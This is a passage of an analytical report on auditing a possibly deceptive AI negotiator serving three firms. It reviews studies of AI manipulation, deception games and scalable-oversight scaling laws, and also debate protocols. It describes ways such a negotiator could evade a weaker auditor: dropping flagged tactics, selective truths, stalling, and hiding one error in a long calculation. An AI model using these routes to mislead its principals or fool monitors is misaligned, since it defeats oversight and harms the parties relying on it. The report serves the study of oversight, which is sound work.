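*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports related evidence on people. Participants chose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2% of people picked one. When the researchers also told people in advance about the promotion and labelled the sponsored titles, 55.5% still did. The difference was not significant, and the true effect of the warning is unlikely to exceed about 13 percentage points. That is well below the warden's 35, but choosing a book has no right answer, and someone who knew a title was sponsored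 may still have wanted to read it.

If this carries over to bargaining, telling A at the outset that the negotiator may have an agenda would not protect A much. The human study of the warden can't settle this because no group received only a general warning. Wachowiak and colleagues say it is unclear whether people responded to the concrete advice, to any alert, or merely to the warden's presence.

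### An adversary with no reason to hide

The researchers instructed the warden to look for tactics such as false urgency and guilt, for suspicious claims, and for pressure that grows when the person resists. The adversary often used such tactics. In one board pitch, it told a participant that "settling for a runner-up spot" would not suit the team's reputation. The adversary's general instructions do not mention a warden, and the researchers used existing models without training them to get past one. The results therefore describe an adversary that does not adapt its persuasion to a warden. A negotiator that knew about the warden could avoid the listed tactics.

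That would help A only if the negotiator lost influence by doing so. In the e-book experiment, hiding did reduce the chatbot's influence. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to conceal its intentions, the share of people who noticed any steering fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, and the share who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still much higher than the 22.4% who picked one when using a search page that put sponsored books near the top.

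Other evidence suggests that a model can use manipulative tactics less often and lose little persuasiveness. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. They told one version to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, and the other to pursue it without deceiving anyone or inventing information. In conversations about public policy, the first version used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its responses and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less persuasion, but they may not have reduced it, since a model may try such appeals when people resist.

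The manipulative instructions did help on some measures in conversations about investments and health. But an adviser that looks for guilt and pressure will tend to catch clumsy persuasion, which a negotiator can sometimes avoid without losing much effectiveness. The 30.4% success rate against the warden is therefore probably too optimistic for a negotiator that expects an audit.

### From one decision to several rounds

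Participants in the warden study talked for several turns but usually made one decision at the end, and they lost little by refusing the adversary. A three-firm negotiation has several rounds of offers, and each offer is worth taking only if the other firms do their part. The board game *Diplomacy* is closer to such a negotiation. Seven players bargain in private, two at a time, about where to move their armies, and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

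Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to detect lies in games between people who labelled their own lies as they played. Of the 1,000 messages in the main test, 80 were lies. An off-the-shelf language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 45.5% of all messages. Of those it flagged, 9.5% were lies, hardly better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random, even though the model could see the board and a prediction of the sender's moves.

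The researchers' own tool was much more precise. It borrows from Cicero, an AI system that plays *Diplomacy* at a human level and can estimate how well each player will do after any set of moves. For each proposal, the tool calculates how attractive the deal is to the recipient if the sender keeps its word, how much the recipient loses if the sender breaks it, and how much the sender gains if the recipient goes along. A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message. Of the 20 messages the tool flagged, 19 were lies, a precision of 95%. But it missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of those contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate.

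Llama 3.1 is an old model, and today's small models would probably do better. The tool's advantage came from having information about what each player stood to gain. An adviser to Firm A lacks the equivalent information about the limits of B and C, so it can't calculate whether the negotiator's story about B is too convenient. An auditor who reads all three conversations could make a better estimate.

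### Tailored arguments and tailored offers

A negotiator that talks to each firm alone can also adapt its arguments to each listener. In half of the adversarial conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues gave the adversary a profile of the participant, with scores on a standard personality test and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. The profile made no significant difference in any scenario. Its estimated effect on success ranged from an 18.8-point decrease in hiring to a 20.1-point increase in the board pitch.

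The researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect an effect. With about 30 personalised and 30 ordinary conversations per scenario, a difference had to be around 25 points to be significant. The much larger simulations also showed almost no effect. Without a warden, the estimated success rate was 29.7% with a profile and 27.7% without one. However, a language model playing a neurotic or trusting character may not have the weaknesses of a real person with that profile.

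Other experiments have had mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) contrasts a 2025 study of political persuasion, in which personalisation mattered little compared with the choice of model, training and rhetorical strategy, with a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles made them more willing to pay or donate. One explanation, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) attributes to Teeny and Matz, is that tailoring to demographics fails when people don't care about those traits, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. The warden study is slight evidence against this, since its profiles included personality. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations did better than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

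These experiments provide little evidence about tailored offers, because they changed how a model argued for a fixed choice, whereas a negotiator can change the choice itself. If it knows that A can pay $6 million, it can ask for that amount without any insight into the personality of A's finance director. Liu's bargaining agents lost their entire advantage when they disclosed their limit. An auditor could therefore reasonably focus less on whether the negotiator flatters one director and quotes figures to another, and more on whether each firm's price tracks what that firm confided.

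### Human auditors and persuasive messages

The auditor may also be a person, and the negotiator's messages could persuade the auditor as well as A. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the political issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In a separate test with real money, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, after subtracting what people gave following an unrelated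 chat.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they said more. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

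A human auditor should therefore have each claim checked rather than trust a general impression that the negotiator sounds honest. Three conversations like these would contain more than a hundred claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had software extract the claims and verify them by searching the web, but a web search cannot reveal what Firm B offered in private. An auditor would probably do better than the participants, who were not told to look for falsehoods and had no documents to compare, but the study did not measure how much better.

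The AI systems' influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the debaters and other human persuaders no longer had any detectable influence. This fading does little to protect a firm that signs a contract the same evening it is persuaded.

Limiting the length and pace of the negotiator's messages looks more promising. In the experiment, such limits lowered the AI systems' persuasiveness, though only to the level of coached debating champions. They also cut the number of claims by two thirds, which would reduce the auditor's work. The limits might do less in a negotiation, where a single false claim about another firm's offer can be enough to mislead the other side.

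## Whether detection keeps up with deception as the capability gap grows

A weak adviser may protect people from today's models and still fail against a negotiator several generations ahead of it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly an overseer's chances of success fall as the capability gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. For the three firms, the overseer would be the auditor and the opponent the negotiator. Up to 14 language models took part in each game, each playing both roles.

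### Separate ratings for the two roles

A model can be good at deceiving and poor at detecting deception, so Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

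Under the rating formula, an overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9.1% of the time. The researchers chose the ratings for which the formula best matched the observed win rates.

They then related each role rating to general ability, which they measured with the vote-based LMArena scores that Zhang and colleagues also used. They proposed that a role rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once better play is impossible. If *g* is general ability, the slope runs from *g*₁ to *g*₂, and the two plateaus have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, then the role rating is

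- *E*₁ when *g* is at or below *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂.

The slope *α* equals (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*g*₂ − *g*₁). With a slope of 0.5, for example, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points to the role rating.

Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then 6, 11, 16 and 21, because no reply can prevent the next number in the sequence. They asked each language model to write a program to play the game. The weakest models' programs played badly. Ratings rose with model ability in the middle of the range and levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy.

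Whether detection keeps up depends on the slopes, meaning how much each role rating rises with general ability. Suppose detection has a slope of 1 and deception a slope of 0.5, and an auditor and a negotiator start with equal general ability and equal role ratings. If the negotiator gains 400 points of general ability and the auditor gains none, the negotiator's role rating rises by 200 and the auditor wins only 24% of the time. If the auditor then gains 400 points too, it leads by 200 and wins 76% of the time. A steeper slope for detection therefore helps the three firms only if they keep upgrading their auditor, because an auditor that stays the same wins less often as the negotiator improves, provided deception's slope is above zero.

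### Mafia and Debate

Mafia is one of two games in the study that depend on communication. Five villagers try to identify one hidden Mafia player, who eliminates a villager each night. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins if only one villager is left. Skill in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but it rose faster for the villagers.

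This is encouraging, although the villagers could question the Mafia player, which an auditor who only reads the negotiator's messages can't do. In one game, a villager asked the Mafia player what she would do differently if she were Mafia, and the Mafia player replied that the question seemed designed to trap her. The steeper slope may also be partly due to the number of players on each side. One model played all five villagers, so using a better overseer improved five players, while using a better opponent improved only one.

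In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer is a judge who picks an answer without seeing the source material. One model plays both debaters. It is the overseer's opponent, and it wins if the judge picks the wrong answer. On questions that test for common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On the fourth set, neither judges nor debaters did much better as they became more capable.

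Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because a more persuasive advocate of the wrong answer also faces a more persuasive advocate of the right one. Firm A has no opposing advocate to listen to when it talks to the negotiator alone, so the flat rating doesn't show that A would be safe from a more persuasive negotiator.

### Evidence that deception improves faster

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found nearly the opposite of the Mafia result. The game has five crewmates and two impostors, who kill crewmates while posing as crew. Over 2,054 games among 18 models, frontier and reasoning models were much better impostors than smaller models and models without special training in reasoning. As crewmates, the two groups did about equally well.

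The difference may partly reflect how the two studies composed their teams. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso assigned models to players at random. A crewmate won or lost with four others, often different models, while an impostor had only one partner. A model's own skill therefore affected its crewmate rating less, which would push the detection ratings closer together even if the models differed greatly in their ability to detect lies. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. In the Mafia experiment, upgrading the overseer improved the whole village, which would have exaggerated the slope for detection. Neither slope can be applied directly to one auditor and one negotiator.

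*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Ten copies of the same model played each game, three as traitors. With GPT-4o, 93% of the traitors survived, compared with 33% for the two other models, and the loyal players' votes identified a traitor only 10% of the time. Voting at random would have done better, since three of the eight other players were traitors on the first day. Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection. However, because GPT-4o played both sides, the results don't establish whether its traitors were unusually convincing or its loyal players unusually gullible. There were only ten games per model, and Curvo calls the findings preliminary.

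*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) separated the skills of deceiving, detecting and disclosing more carefully. In its simplified version of Mafia, a detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide whom to believe. An auditor would be in a similar position to the villager if Firm B and the negotiator gave different accounts of what B had offered. Ten models played 14,000 games. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini chose correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is about chance. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was also a better detector than Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model at the time.

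Their formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*),

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. When the researchers tested it on combinations of models left out of the fitting, its error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting an even chance.

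In this formula, a more sensitive villager favours whichever player is more skilful. Doubling *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12% if the detective is one unit more skilful, but raises it from 73% to 88% if the mafioso is. An auditor who listens closely to both accounts could therefore do worse than an inattentive one when the negotiator argues better than B's representative. Costa and Vicente warn that their formula is an approximation for small differences in skill, and its largest errors came where it predicted that the mafioso would usually win. This makes it least reliable for the wide gaps that matter most here.

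### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one overseer, a chain of overseers might cover it in smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The three firms could use a small model to vet a medium-sized one, which would then audit the negotiator.

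Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. When both slopes are 1, this gives

*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D* − *S* + *S*/*n*)/400))^(−*n*),

where *n* is the number of steps, *S* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and *D* is the final opponent's role rating minus the first overseer's. The table gives the results for a general gap of 400 points.

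| Steps | Final opponent's role rating is 400 higher (*D* = 400) | Role ratings are equal (*D* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the middle column, the game favours neither role, so an overseer and an opponent of the same general ability would have equal chances. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent rated 200 points higher and wins 24% of the time. The chance that both overseers win is 24% of 24%, or 5.8%, which is lower than the chance of success when attempting the whole gap at once.

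In the last column, the game favours the overseer, who would lead an equally able opponent by 400 points. With only one step, the general gap of 400 cancels that lead. With two steps, each overseer keeps a lead of 200 and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. With four steps, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52.0% of the time because all four must win.

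A chain therefore helps only when the game gives the overseer more than a slight advantage. By the same formula, two steps beat one at this gap only if the overseer would win at least 73% of games against an equally able opponent. Nobody has measured this win rate for a negotiation audit, so the firms cannot yet know whether an intermediate auditor would help.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. With a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The researchers' plain-language summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the chance of success close to zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it settles near 50%.

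### How far to trust the 400-point figures

The Debate estimate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random, even with three rounds of argument and the best available chain, although it looks much better than the other figures.

The 13.5% figure for Mafia is low enough to raise doubts about the method. If the players eliminated someone at random each day, the villagers would win 37% to 47% of games by a rough calculation from the rules, depending on whether the game starts with a day or a night. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win any of their games except Debate, which seems wrong for Mafia. A success rate of 13.5% would mean that the villagers did worse by listening to the discussion than by ignoring it. This is possible, since Curvo's GPT-4o players voted worse than chance. But the figure may also result from extrapolating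 a straight line too far, since the general ratings of the 14 models range from 1103 to 1377 and no two of them were 400 points apart.

The games also provide little evidence about false alarms because, as in the used-car experiment, there is always someone to catch. One player in every Mafia game is the Mafia, and one debater in every debate is wrong.

Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, using ordinary models instructed to deceive. They note that training a model to behave adversarially over time would be more realistic. The formula also multiplies the chances for each link in a chain, which is accurate only if the links fail independently or nearly so. Two auditors with similar training might miss the same trick. The researchers acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors worse or milder.

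General ratings are a weak guide to skill in a particular role, as Liang and Xu's results for bargaining suggested. *SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models on several social skills, and its deception ratings rank the models almost exactly as its overall ratings do. But in negotiation, the nine models below the leader are within 27 points of one another, and the games could not reliably separate any two of them. If the auditor is a person, there may be no usable rating. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from games among language models are relative to other models and cannot be compared with human ability.

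A rating also doesn't show whether a capable negotiator will choose to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) measures how often models deceive with and without an inducement. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement in tool-use tasks, but they tended to deceive slightly more in coding. Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models of similar coding ability. The firms would therefore need evidence about the particular model behind their negotiator, as well as the gap between its leaderboard rating and the auditor's.

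No one seems to have directly replicated the chain result with newer models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the result as background but develops a different method. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the formulas are still useful for working out which measurements the firms would need.

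### Checks that more capability cannot beat

A weak auditor's best hope is the upper plateau, where it can carry out a check perfectly and a more capable negotiator gains no further advantage on that check. In the counting game, for example, a first player who knows the sequence beats even a brilliant opponent.

Some parts of a negotiation audit might not get harder as the negotiator becomes more capable, because even a stronger negotiator cannot make two different figures equal. For example, the auditor can check whether the three firms' shares add up to $12 million, and whether an offer that the negotiator attributes to B matches the one in B's own conversation.

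A plateau means only that a role rating has stopped rising, so it does not guarantee a good result. If the negotiator's rating levels off 400 points above the auditor's, the auditor will keep losing ten times out of eleven. The firms need checks in which the plateau favours the auditor, such as an exact comparison of two numbers.

The negotiator can also avoid the check, whereas the rules of the counting game leave no other way to win. A negotiator that can't safely misquote B's offer can tell A that B's board is nervous about costs, which may be true and contains no figure for the auditor to compare. Selective truth has no known upper plateau, since a more capable negotiator may keep finding more effective things to mention and leave out. Judging whether $5.5 million is a fair price for A has no known upper plateau either, because the auditor has no perfect method to learn.

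Auditors could check more of the negotiator's conduct if the firms required it to report every offer as a figure, with the name of the firm that made it. To mislead A about B's offer, the negotiator would then have to report a false number or leave out a required report, and a weak auditor could detect either. This would not stop the negotiator from influencing A in other ways.

The auditor also has to know which comparison to make. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where the signs of misconduct could be made more or less obvious. When the signs were most obvious, a program of about 20 lines could detect them perfectly. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did not clearly do better, although with nine models the study could have detected only a large effect. When told what to compare,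 the models were right almost every time. Part of the original shortfall remains unexplained, so capability may still play some role.

In trusted monitoring generally, what a monitor misses may depend as much on its instructions as on its capability, which would fit the simulations in which weak wardens stopped nearly as many adversaries as strong ones. Telling the auditor to compare every figure attributed to B with B's own messages might help the three firms more than using a larger auditor, but it would catch only the kind of lie that whoever wrote the instruction had anticipated.

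## The case for cross-examination by each party's own adviser

A firm that stands to lose from a false claim has a reason to question it even if nobody anticipated that kind of lie. One proposal is therefore to let each firm's adviser read what the negotiator tells that firm and question the negotiator about it.

Suppose the negotiator falsely tells A that B has refused to pay more than $3.5 million. A's adviser can't see B's real offer of $4 million, but it can ask when B refused, whether the refusal was final and whether B put it in writing. The adviser then checks any document the negotiator produces. If the negotiator replies that B's position is confidential, the adviser can tell A not to raise its offer without proof, or it can send an objection to a common auditor who has access to B's conversation. B's and C's advisers do the same with what the negotiator tells their firms.

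The auditor then rules only on claims that an adviser disputes. It doesn't have to anticipate the negotiator's strategies, provided that some adviser notices when a strategy is hurting its firm. Theories from economics and AI research support this idea, but they rest on conditions that a negotiation only partly meets.

### What opposed parties reveal

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that a decision-maker will learn everything relevant if competing parties try to influence the decision. Information in the paper's model is verifiable, so the parties can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

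Under that condition, even a single biased party may reveal everything. Suppose Firm A has a laboratory report that puts the cost of treating its waste water at $1, $2, $3 or $4 million, each equally likely beforehand. A will pay more if the cost is high, and it can hide the report but not alter it. If the auditor took silence to mean the average of $2.5 million, A would show a report of $1 million or $2 million. Silence would then mean $3 million or $4 million, an average of $3.5 million, so A would also show a report of $3 million. Only a firm with a $4 million report has nothing to gain from showing it, so an auditor who follows this reasoning can infer that figure from silence.

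This requires a shrewd auditor, who knows that the report exists, what it might contain and what A would like it to contain. Real people are often less shrewd. In a simple laboratory disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) for *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the less favourable, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

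Competition between the parties can make up for an auditor's lack of shrewdness. Suppose the full evidence would justify A paying $5 million. If the auditor is about to settle on $5.5 million because a document is missing, A gains by producing it. If the figure is about to be $4.5 million, B and C gain by producing evidence that corrects the mistake. The auditor doesn't need to know which documents to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Without such opposition, competition is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated decision-maker.

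The parties don't need to be able to prove everything. Lipman and Seppi (1995) show in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* that "surprisingly little provability is needed" if the decision-maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences. This suits cross-examination, where an adviser may need only one document to rebut a claim. But it matters a great deal that nobody can forge that document. In Vaccari (2023), *Competition in costly talk*, two fully informed senders with conflicting interests can misreport at a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and the decision-maker then learns only part of the truth.

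The theory works least well for the lie about B's offer. Although the firms' interests are opposed, nobody has both a motive to correct the lie and the evidence to do so. A would like the auditor to know that B offered $4 million, but A has no evidence of it. B has the evidence but benefits from keeping quiet, because anything extra that A pays can reduce B's share. The negotiator also has the evidence, but it is telling the lie.

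When the negotiator won't document B's refusal, A's adviser can infer much less from that silence than the shrewd auditor can from a missing report. The negotiator may have invented the refusal, but an honest negotiator would often decline as well, because B spoke in confidence. The economic argument therefore supports cross-examination about facts that the disadvantaged firm can document, such as the laboratory report or the engineers' estimate. To check what another firm said in private, the adviser still needs an auditor with access to those communications.

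### Checking one disputed step

AI research offers an argument for cases where a judge could not follow all the evidence even if both sides produced it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate a question in short statements, with one winning exactly when the other loses. A person judges which system said the most true and useful things. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they stress that whether this holds in a given setting must be tested empirically.

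Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The judge can test one number but has no time to test a million. Alice also has to state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, Bob points again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number. In the same way, a dispute over a cost estimate for the waste-water plant with 1,024 entries would narrow to one entry after ten rounds.

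Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of computational complexity. Let *H* be a check that the judge can do quickly, with the result 1 if the judge accepts the answer to question *q*. If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

where *x* is a proof that Alice supplies. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. If Bob can reply with any objection *y*, the judge can settle questions of the form

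there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Alice now wins only if her answer survives every possible objection. With many alternating turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger than NP that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The researchers call this only an analogy, because it assumes both debaters play perfectly.

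Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which ones to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could select pixels but not change them, and Milgrom and Roberts impose the same condition on evidence. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers the coin, and A's adviser has the same problem with B's offer, which it cannot see.

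The debaters in the proposal also learn by playing against each other, so they should be about equally strong, whereas A's adviser may be much weaker than the negotiator. Bob also has to know which half of the range contains the false figure. Even in a very simple formal model of debate, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, find incentives to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing. A negotiator that wants A to sign this evening could answer every question at length until the evening is over. To discourage this, the adviser should be able to win and have the signature postponed by showing that the matter can't be settled in time. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that the judge in a debate should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.

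Some disputes depend on weighing several considerations rather than on a single step. Irving and colleagues expect their method to work well when the considerations can simply be added together, like the entries in a cost estimate, but they are unsure about other ways of weighing evidence. For example, a fair share of the plant may depend on volume, treatment cost and ability to pay, with no agreed formula for combining them.

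Irving and colleagues also describe a way to mislead without making any false step. In a simulation with random elements, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the overall result is extremely unlikely. A forecast of the plant's running costs could mislead in the same way if it contained fifty assumptions, each within the reasonable range but slightly unfavourable to A. A's adviser would find no single assumption to dispute. The adviser could present an equally plausible forecast that favours A, but Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could do the same against a reasonable forecast, and they leave the problem open.

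### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the method with human judges and debaters and found a more general difficulty. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them, though they fixed several other problems.

Suppose the negotiator justifies A's $6 million with a calculation of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. A's adviser can tell that the result is implausible, but every step looks fine to it. It can't play the halving game, because it doesn't know which half to dispute. It would have to guess correctly about seven times in a row, which happens less than once in a hundred tries. The auditor can't take the adviser's word that there is an error somewhere, since an adviser could say that about any long and correct calculation.

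Shorter arguments would help, but they aren't always available. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation short enough for an AI system to follow can become far too long to write out once every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. A debate then has to explore one path through the argument, and the honest debater may be unable to choose the right one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a reply, in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the prover's reward for a challenge is

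*A*(*z* − *p*),

where *p* is the estimate, *z* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false, and *A* is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high.

In the 100-step calculation, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't expect to gain by challenging these estimates. If it says an estimate is too low, it has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, for an average of zero. Yet if the 100 steps are independent and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole calculation has only a 37% chance of being right, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. The proof generalizes this by showing that the prover's expected gain in each round stays below a small number, and then adding up the rounds.

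However, an honest prover can also lose under this protocol with a correct argument. If the estimator gave each of a hundred steps 99%, a calculation with no errors would still come out at 37%. The guarantee therefore covers only claims that have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly, and some true claims may not have one. An argument about A's share is more likely to be stable if it rests on a few rough quantities, such as the volume of each firm's waste water, than if it needs a hundred steps to be exactly right.

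The protocol also assumes that the estimator has about as much computing power as the prover. This is a serious limitation here, because A's adviser is supposed to be useful even when it is less capable than the negotiator. A negotiator that planted the error itself would know that the other 99 steps are sound, so it could safely challenge the estimate for any of them. The adviser also cannot learn what B said in private by estimating probabilities.

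### Why separate questioning is not enough

Detectives question suspects in separate rooms so that the suspects can't adjust their stories to match. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson turned this idea into a method of proof called the multi-prover interactive proof. In such a proof, a weak verifier questions two powerful provers, who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

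For example, suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a large map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier names one country to each prover and asks for its colour. If it names the same country to both, their answers must agree, and if it names two neighbours, their answers must differ. If the claim is false, any plan the provers make in advance must fail for some pair of questions, and the verifier will eventually ask such a pair. But a single prover that hears both questions can give the same colour when the countries are the same and different colours when they are neighbours, so it will pass every time even though no such colouring exists.

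The three advisers question a single negotiator, which receives all their questions and has access to everything it has told each firm. If A's adviser and C's adviser both ask how long the plant will last, the negotiator can make its answers match. The firms could partly restore the separation by putting each adviser's questions to a separate copy of the negotiator, saved before the questioning began. No copy would have access to the others' answers, so the copies would be more likely to contradict one another if the negotiator was making up its answers.

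But even complete separation would not expose the lie about B. The map method works because the answers supporting a false claim about the map can't all be consistent. "B won't go above $3.5 million" is false but consistent, so every copy can repeat it. To refute it, someone has to consult a source that the negotiator doesn't control, such as B itself or a complete record of B's conversation.

### Where the firms' interests overlap

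B has little reason to help. The contract that exploits A saves B and C $500,000 each, compared with an equal division of the gains. B's adviser may notice that B is paying less than it offered and that another firm must be making up the difference. But the adviser works for B, so it doesn't object. The auditor receives one complaint from A's adviser and two reports that the negotiation went well.

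An auditor who counted objections would therefore side with the majority against the victim. The advisers of B and C could also cooperate, for example by both vouching for a cost formula that burdens A, which would look like independent confirmation. The auditor has to judge an objection on its evidence, and should ask what a supporting adviser's firm stands to gain.

The firms also have interests in common, which can make an adviser keep quiet. Suppose A's adviser discovers that the engineers have doubts about the plant's thirty-year lifetime. The adviser could use this to argue for a lower price, but the news might also drive C out of the project, and A would then lose its whole gain. A may prefer to say nothing, in which case C signs without knowing. A debater has no reason to let a false claim pass when one side's loss is the other's gain, but these firms have $3 million of gains to share,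 which they could lose if an adviser exposes a false claim.

Advisers will also differ in quality, so the auditor has to interpret their silence differently. A claim is probably sound if a strong adviser doesn't object to it, but a weak adviser may have missed a problem. Sharif and Swank (2019) studied a related situation in which more powerful parties have easier access to information. In their model, these parties influence decisions more often when the stakes are large enough, but on average decisions do not depend on the parties' relative strength. When nobody provides any information, decisions lean towards the weaker parties, because a powerful party would probably have found and shown any evidence in its favour.

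An auditor could make the same allowance for A if it knew that A's adviser was the weakest of the three. But it would need a better measure of the advisers' abilities than general ratings. A could instead hire an adviser built on the negotiator's own model, but the two might share blind spots.

Sharif and Swank also find that compelling parties to supply information removes their incentive to collect it. If the firms required every adviser to hand over whatever it learned, A might stop its adviser from commissioning a laboratory report that could turn out badly for A. A rule that covers only the documents an adviser relies on would weaken the incentive less.

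### Whether advisers keep their own principal's secrets

An adviser can give away information by questioning the negotiator. If A has not revealed its limit, a detailed question about how to finance a payment of $6 million suggests that A is considering one. If A has revealed its limit in confidence, an adviser's objection could still disclose it to the common auditor, and through the auditor to B.

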